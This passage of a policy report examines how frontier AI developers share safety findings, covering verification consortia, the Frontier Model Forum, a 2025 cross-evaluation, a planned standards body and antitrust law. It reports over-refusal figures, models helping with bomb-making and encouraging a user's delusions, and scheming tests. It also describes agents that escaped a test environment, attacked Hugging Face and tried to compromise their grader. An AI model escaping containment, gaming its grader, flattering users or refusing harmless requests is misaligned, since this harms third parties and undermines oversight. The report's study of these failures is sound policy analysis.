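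The companies contribute money and computing power, which reveal nothing about their models, so rivals can support the same research without having to trust one another with secrets. UK AISI also gives small research groups access to more computing power than they could afford, and saves each company from having to find and assess those groups.

All developers can use what these researchers publish, including those that did not help fund the work. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's terms, the spillover is close to 1, the level at which joint planning helps most and free-riding is easiest. The contributions are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so they are weak evidence that the companies would share anything they valued more.

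Outside researchers may also lack access to the newest models and to records of how agents have misbehaved inside a company, even if they have good ideas about controlling an advanced agent. The Alignment Project can produce knowledge that is new to every developer, but it does little to spread what one developer already knows.

### Agreeing on what to study

Competing developers may find it easier to agree on research questions than to share results. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and American and Chinese universities. They drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It covers how to assess an AI system's risks, how to build systems that people can trust, and how to monitor systems already in use and intervene in them.

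The agenda does not commit any company to funding the research or sharing its results. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, in which parties recognise shared views or pursue common goals separately. Their example of collaboration, in which parties work together, is joint testing by the American and British institutes. A common agenda could still save some effort if a developer uses it to see which problems its competitors also consider open.

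Bucknall and colleagues ask which subjects rival states could safely work on together, and identify four risks. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with another, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They conclude that the most suitable subjects may be protocols, which reveal little new information, and research on verification. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or data centre without relying on its owner's word. For instance, a check might show that a company was using its chips to serve customers rather than to train a new model.

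A device that measures how a company uses its chips does not improve anyone's model, so the first two dangers are small. Protecting sensitive information is harder, because a very thorough check could reveal the company's training methods. Each side would also have to inspect the device for backdoors, which gives them a reason to build it together, since neither would trust one that the other had built alone.

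There are precedents from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear arms agreements. In the early 1960s the Americans also shared the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides benefited from avoiding accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. An AI developer could similarly share a safeguard that it can explain separately from the model it protects.

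Verification could be just as useful to competing American companies, which may also be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word. A trustworthy check would reduce this problem even if the companies didn't trust each other.

### A consortium for verification

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants CAISI to lead an AI Verification Consortium jointly with industry. It would build and deploy prototypes of verification technology, and arrange for government, industry and nonprofit partners to test them on shared AI hardware. CAISI would also run philanthropically funded prize competitions. In the most ambitious part of the plan, the consortium would coordinate the construction of a data centre that is verifiable throughout.

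The proposal responds to a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. IFP suggests thresholds for the kinds of automated research that could be most dangerous. If research crossed a threshold, policy would encourage companies to shift staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading the use of existing AI.

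A company has little reason to accept such a limit if its competitors can secretly ignore it. IFP says policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and verification is one way to meet that condition. IFP also wants measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved less risky than the letter's signatories fear. Verification might qualify, since a customer could use similar technology to check that a data centre had handled its data as promised.

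IFP has argued that SEMATECH's members lost interest once outsiders could use its results. This should be less of a problem for AI verification tools. Chipmakers wanted better equipment than their competitors had, but an AI developer that accepts limits wants its competitors to use the same verification tools, so it would gain from giving them away.

CAISI may not be ready to lead this work. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, compared with roughly $15 million in 2026. CAISI's experience is in testing models, and a verification consortium would also need people who understand chips and data centres. Even a successful demonstration would not show whether companies would let anyone install the technology in the data centres where they train their best models.

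### A SEMATECH for AI with an end date

The Fulcrum's SEMATECH for AI would be broader, since it would also study new kinds of AI. Sharing ideas for these could make models more capable everywhere, which is the first danger that Bucknall and colleagues describe. A version that worked only on testing and on monitoring agents would avoid most of this danger.

The government and the developers could split the cost of a shared laboratory for five years, after which public funding would end. Money need not be an obstacle. At SEMATECH's rate of 1% of sales, but without its maximum fee, a developer with $20 billion in sales would pay $200 million a year, more than twice what IFP wants for CAISI. Researchers would be harder to get, because a developer that lends its best safety staff to the laboratory has fewer of them to work on its next model.

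A time limit on government funding would show whether members found the work useful enough to pay for on their own, as SEMATECH's members did after federal funding ended. It would also give officials an easy way to close a body that has failed.

But a deadline can discourage sharing. If everyone knows the consortium will close in December, a developer can withhold a finding that month without competitors withholding later findings in return. Its competitors can work this out, so they have less reason to share in November, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month. Developers may not think this far ahead, but they would probably become less open as the end approached. A deadline also favours projects that will finish in time, which could give the consortium the same short-term focus as SEMATECH.

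The government would do better to set an end date for the subsidy and let the members decide whether to continue. They would then still have a reason to keep their competitors' goodwill in the fifth year, and the government would still learn whether they thought the consortium was worth paying for.

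## What do developers do together without a government broker?

Frontier developers already exchange some safety findings through their own organisation, and two of them have tested each other's models. In 2026 they also made several joint public promises about safety. A government broker adds little by repeating what companies already do well, so their record helps show where a broker would be useful.

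A joint announcement by competitors may lead to shared research, in which at least one company learns something from another's work. Or it may lead only to parallel commitments, in which every company promises to do the same thing separately, such as hiring an auditor. Parallel commitments can make each company's models safer, but no developer learns what its competitors know.

### The Frontier Model Forum

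Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The industry funds this nonprofit to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies share information with one another and with outsiders such as governments. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, and had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations on AI security (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). xAI is not a member, so the Forum includes four of the five companies usually counted as frontier developers.

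Provan and Kenis would call the Forum a separate administrative body. Developers evidently don't need a government to set one up.

In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to share sensitive information. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers:

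- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model or manipulate it, and how;
- "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyber-attack or act on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, last updated in May 2026 or later, still lists the same categories. They don't include training techniques that make a model both safer and more useful.

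The Forum began cautiously, by making sure the right researchers at other companies heard about it when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Those companies could have read the publications anyway, so they mainly benefited by finding out sooner.

By February 2026 members had shared information in all three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which a developer can run against its own model before release. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking, for example, that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. This goes further than exchanging warnings, because the members jointly built resources they could all use.

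Developers may also have cooperated against a common opponent. *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models. The copying method, distillation, trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Meserole told Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, which makes distillation a safety problem. It also takes business from the original developer, so the companies would have had a strong reason to cooperate even if they cared nothing about safety.

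The Forum has not published how many findings its members have shared, which members supplied them, or how many flaws they fixed as a result. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter observes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that reads others' reports but contributes none. The Forum's account is specific enough to make it credible that members share findings, but it gives no example of a company fixing a flaw after a competitor's warning.

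The Forum wants to extend the arrangement to non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to add channels to governments. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might informally brief officials about a new ability or the early results of attacks on its own model. Companies need clearer protections before they will do this freely. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what competitors may tell one another, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. He also advised lawmakers to build on existing channels because new institutions would take longer to become effective.

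### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own report (OpenAI, 2025). All the models were already on sale. Each company switched off some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

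| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping users do harm, and undermining safety tests or oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming |
| Good results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Both models scored perfectly on a test of guarding a password |
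| Bad results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Models refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts, and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

For the largest part of its work, Anthropic used an AI agent to test the other models. The agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse harmful requests, invented situations and played the user in thousands of long conversations. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues averaged the misuse scores from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

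GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs, planning terrorist attacks and shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web. The agent had first given them background instructions encouraging them to cooperate, but after that a simple request was usually enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. In the worst cases, a model first advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions after a few more messages. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most.

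o3's caution had a cost. It refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI found a similar trade-off in Anthropic's models, which avoided inventing facts by often declining to answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more, in a test that did not let them look anything up.

o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour in the scheming tests. Claude Opus 4 did worse when OpenAI let it reason before answering.

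Both companies warned against using the results to rank their models. Bowman and colleagues knew their own models better than OpenAI's. They could not test o3-pro, which did not work with their software, or use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning. Their scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios, so the absolute numbers meant little. They tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT, which may have additional safeguards. OpenAI said it designed its tests to be unusually difficult, so failures did not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

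Any company that tests a competitor may favor it by reusing attacks developed against the company's own models. OpenAI did this in a test of conflicting instructions, replaying conversations that human testers had originally devised to defeat its models. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI thought was to be expected. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 5% of 1,000 attacks. If a tester keeps only the 50 attacks that beat the first model, the second will probably fail on two or three of them. Real models tend to share weaknesses, so the difference would be smaller, but the comparison would still be unfair. A government tester could avoid this bias by collecting attacks that had worked against every company's models.

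The exercise produced shared research. Bowman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Anthropic's models, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved their own tools. OpenAI learned less, since Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. But it valued the unfamiliar scenarios, and confirmation from a competitor has some value when a company would otherwise be the only one evaluating its models.

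Neither company took much of a risk. They tested models that any customer could use, showed each other the results before publication, and published on the same day, so neither had to admit its failures alone. This caution meant the findings came too late to improve the models before release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

Mutual testing would also get harder with more companies because, as with separate agreements, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of companies. OpenAI concluded that common testing software and standards would make future exercises easier, and named CAISI and UK AISI among the organisations that could help most with this.

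### From the Hugging Face breach to a planned standards body

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Roughly 95% of them ran an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next major model.

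ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its earlier report that "misconfigurations" at one testing company, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the first developer to identify the fault could have warned the others at almost no commercial cost. But a warning about a badly configured test doesn't fit neatly into the Frontier Model Forum's categories, which mostly concern flaws in models, attacks on them and their dangerous abilities.

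On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates brokers. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, describes his plan as a public-private partnership. The government would oversee the body, the industry would fund it, and its staff would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis thought the body would need substantial funding to hire good people and buy enough computing power for large tests.

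The government seemed interested at first. CNN cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September, The Information cited unnamed people who said the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order then stalled.

There are two explanations for this. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, 李 attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both could be right, since Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against the idea by phone.

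The same unnamed people said the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. Officials would then not have to defend rules that even the leading companies disliked. But competitors need a broker most when they cannot agree, and a government that waits for agreement withholds its help until after that point.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors while safety research fell behind. Employees of several companies had raised this concern in their July letter. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face breach as a sign that existing safeguards were inadequate. He wanted companies to slow down enough to test and secure their models, without stopping.

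His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would then coordinate with one another, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported the essay that day.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun talks before the essay appeared, according to sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. CNN's unnamed sources said that Hassabis's proposal had prompted the talks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on the record on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the talks had lasted several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver, according to Asianet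 Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Most of what is known about the planned body comes from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that it would operate without government oversight and might launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 lists its planned duties:

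- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- certifying auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to add to its testing, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

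The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but METR is one of the organisations SAFA might have to certify.

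As of early December, no one had publicly confirmed that SAFA had launched. Its founders were still asking for rules in other ways. On 1 December, Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* on a new essay by Amodei, who thinks AI development has entered its most dangerous period. OpenAI separately called for constraints on the most advanced models.

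Even if SAFA opens on time, it may have less power than FINRA, the organisation it imitates. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business, and a government agency supervises FINRA. Stan notes that the reports on SAFA do not explain how it would enforce its standards. Without some penalty, a company could leave as soon as a standard delayed an important product.

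### Objections from Meta and open-model developers

Meta thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, and does not want any public or private body to govern them all, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang similarly regards safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. One reasonable argument for this view is that developers who all follow one standard may all miss the same danger. But that argument doesn't address harm to outsiders, which a company has too little reason to prevent, or accidents that damage every developer's reputation.

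Meta's position allows some cooperation. The company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed its agreement to share information. Unlike a common standard, a shared warning leaves each company free to decide how to respond.

Developers of open-weight models have a different worry, that their competitors might write the rules before those rules apply to them. SAFA would decide which models were powerful enough to need assessment. By 李's account, Meta and many open-model developers would probably escape the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached its threshold. Extensive testing could also take a much larger share of a small developer's income than of Google's, a burden like the minimum fee that kept smaller chipmakers out of SEMATECH.

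Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Cohere later joined OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which six governments also backed in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had explained how to enforce the promises.

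A government broker could answer some of these objections by giving smaller developers a say and publishing the reasons for its thresholds. Hassabis's original plan partly did this by including open-source representatives. It is unclear whether the version that the three companies are planning alone would include them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan without waiting for its competitors, promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk supported the essay but made no such promise in his post.

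In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the work, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible. ITPro describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

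An evaluator with this access can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. For example, it could see that a model had repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions during training, even if the model behaved well by the time OpenAI released it. Competitors will learn about such a problem only if the evaluator publishes enough detail about it. OpenAI says public reports will follow, and Goodfire plans to publish its findings, although Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

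An organisation that worked inside several companies could become a kind of private broker, but only if its confidentiality agreements allowed it, and developers have strong reasons to insist on strict terms.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the agreement's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The controls should cover dangers such as cyber-attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

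The accord is voluntary, and the government has not appointed an agency to supervise it or set any penalties. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish a company that broke its public promise. Cato also likes that companies can choose their own auditors without government licensing. However, this also lets a company choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

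CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor; announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways |
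| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. Its "minimum internal standards" will be much harder to judge, because the published commitments don't specify what those standards must contain. Two companies could both meet the January deadline with very different controls.

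The accord therefore consists almost entirely of commitments that each company carries out separately. The main exception is a promise to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices, which could lead to joint work. Participants may also have discussed technical findings at the December meeting. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital communications secret. The White House did not describe the discoveries or say whether the companies had shared them with one another.

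### What a government broker could add

The arrangements differ in how many frontier developers take part and in how much those developers learn from one another.

| Arrangement | Frontier developers taking part | What they learn from one another |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities, in unknown quantities; some joint test data |
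| 2025 cross-evaluation | Anthropic, OpenAI | How their released models performed in a competitor's tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Planned standards authority | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Nothing yet; possibly incident reports |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Little so far |

Only the White House Accord includes all five companies, and it is the one the government convened. This suggests that officials can bring in developers that stay out of industry bodies. But the accord requires very little of its members, which may explain why they all signed. Meta would presumably have been less willing to sign if the White House had asked for common standards.

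A broker could also make exchanges happen earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models only after release, because neither wanted to show a competitor an unfinished product. Government testers already see several companies' models before release, when a warning would be most useful.

Government testers could also check whether companies were sharing honestly, whereas the Forum has to rely on what its members choose to report. If testers found a serious flaw that a developer had known about for months and kept from its competitors, they would at least have a reason to ask why.

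CAISI could use the regular meetings promised in the accord to try collecting a report of one safety failure from each company and releasing all the reports at once, which would take little extra effort.

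## What does the law allow, and what does it protect?

Competitors that want to exchange safety findings have two legal worries. A court might treat their cooperation as an illegal agreement among rivals, and someone might later use their disclosures as evidence against them. Policymakers in Washington have mostly debated the first, but the second may discourage honest reporting just as much.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

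The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, condemning them without asking what effect they had. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, or simply produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

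The choice of test often decides the case. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff has to prove little more than that the companies agreed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff also has to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the companies can respond that it gave customers something better or cheaper.

Courts take a narrow view of what counts as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said that competition was pushing them to release models too early. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees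 as a naked restriction on output.

An official's presence does not make an agreement legal. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity. A government broker can therefore host a meeting of AI developers, but it cannot authorize what they agree there unless Congress has given it that power.

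### Three examples

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards and sends it to OpenAI and Google. The warning contains nothing about Anthropic's prices or customers, and each company decides for itself how to respond. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little harm. The exchange would be riskier if Anthropic also described an unreleased model and its launch date, since competitors could time their own launches around it.

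Building a joint test is also fairly safe, because the companies produce something that they might not have built alone. The legal risk comes from what they agree to do with the test. If they promise not to release any model that fails it, they have limited output, and if they refuse to deal with developers that haven't taken it, they may have organised a boycott.

Joint testing of unreleased models is less certain to be legal, because each company would learn what its competitors were about to sell. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Ordinary commercial secrecy could also explain it.

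An agreement to delay releases is the hardest case. Suppose five developers agree not to release any model above a certain level of hacking ability for three months. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output. Customers would have to wait for better models while the developers kept selling the old ones.

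The details could still change the outcome. Two companies testing each other's unreleased models might agree to delay releasing them until the tests were finished. They could argue that this short delay was a necessary part of a legitimate project, and courts usually judge such restrictions under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

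A safety promise in OpenAI's charter could end up violating Section 1. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Section 1 covers only agreements, so OpenAI could stop competing on its own without violating it. But Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the charter expects the two sides to work out the terms. That could turn a unilateral decision into an agreement between competitors to produce less.

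### Legal tools short of an exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Congress passed the original law in 1984, easing the way for SEMATECH, and later extended it to joint production. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their loss, so a venture that cost its customers $100 million would owe them $100 million instead of $300 million.

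To qualify for this limit, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes the members' names and a general description of the project. This is a small burden for companies building a joint test, but it would be awkward for companies studying an unpatched flaw that they want to keep from attackers.

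Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could fit the Act's broad definition of a joint venture, which includes experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. He proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce a risk, but only after specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous new ability. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

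Companies can also request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The process suits a project with a settled design, such as a shared set of tests. It is less useful in an emergency, because the department needs time to study the plan and developers may have to act within days.

A third source of reassurance is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, misuse and defences. But the analysis also notes that the statement dealt with technical details, such as the signature of an attack, and may not help with discussions about release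 dates or the pace of development.

In 2000, the two agencies issued broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones", which described collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and motivated to do similar work. Counting only the five usual frontier developers, a project between two of them might have qualified because three would remain outside, but a project among all five could not have, even though a safety warning is most useful when everyone receives it.

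The agencies withdrew the guidelines because the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later changes in antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. Felstead wants that guidance to include explicit safe harbours for safety research.

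The table applies these tools to the three examples. The entries are judgements about how well each tool fits.

| Tool | Sharing a vulnerability | Building a joint test | Agreeing to delay releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and production act | Useful within a joint research project | Good fit | Excluded |
| Business review letter | Too slow for a single warning, but could approve a standing arrangement | Good fit | Possible, but a favourable answer is less likely |
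| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Close analogy | Helps with the exchange of attacks and defences | Little help |
| 2000 guidelines, now withdrawn | Helped, without covering AI specifically | Safety zone if enough independent research remained | No safety zone |

Guidance tells companies only what the agencies themselves intend to do. Customers, competitors and state attorneys general can still bring their own antitrust cases. According to Mondaq, judges may find federal guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it. An agency can explain how it understands an existing exemption but cannot create a new one.

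### European and British rules

A developer that sells worldwide also has to follow foreign competition law. The European Union distinguishes agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that restrict it only in effect, roughly as American law does. Companies can defend either kind by showing that it produces benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, and restricts competition no more than necessary.

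EU Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many research agreements in advance. Felstead quotes its reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Competing companies can generally use the exemption if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and they normally have to give every partner access to the final results. Britain has a similar exemption with the same limit.

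Frontier developers may exceed that limit, depending on how the authorities define the market. If they do, their agreement would not automatically be illegal, but they would have to justify it individually. Neither exemption covers an agreement that simply limits output, so an American law permitting a joint delay would not protect the companies under EU or UK law.

### Do developers need an exemption?

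Felstead argues for changing the law because the threat of an investigation deters companies from coordinating on safety. An investigation is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that eventually wins. Anthropic made a similar point to the US government in 2024, when it asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law already allowed.

In September 2026, after Amodei called for coordinated pacing in his essay, officials from both parties said developers did not need an exemption. Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies might use safety rules to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan said existing laws could deal with dangerous products and had "no AI exemption".

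Two officials who have led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division took a similar view. Stanley Woodward, its current head, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Bloomberg reported that he was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said AI companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

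The developers' behaviour mostly supports the officials' view on sharing vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's members share sensitive information without an exemption, and OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to discuss a standards authority. But the Forum's agreement took about a year to work out. Legal uncertainty probably slows such sharing without stopping it, though nobody knows how many exchanges cautious lawyers have prevented.

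Kanter's argument is weaker for delays. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A company can make its own model safer without consulting anyone, but if it slows down alone, it may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Woodward's offer of a meeting doesn't solve this problem either, since he cannot stop a customer from suing.

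A compulsory rule would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty. If the law required every developer to pass a test before releasing a model, developers would need no agreement with one another. The rule would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary delay. But Congress would have to pass it, and Felstead thinks gridlock makes even a narrow antitrust reform difficult.

In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom preferred guidance to an exemption. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who wanted prompt answers to requests for business review letters, and another who thought guidance would be easier to change as the technology developed. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, arguing that major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to prevent serious harm. The Chamber published selected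 anonymous answers and no vote count, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view was.

One expert objected even to letting antitrust authorities weigh safety against lost competition. The 1978 engineers' case arguably rules this out, and antitrust officials have no special expertise in AI safety. If they accepted safety as an excuse, companies might also ask them to weigh other social goals. On this view, a plan to delay releases would need permission from lawmakers or a safety regulator, because antitrust officials could not properly decide whether the danger justified the delay.

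### Who an exemption could shut out

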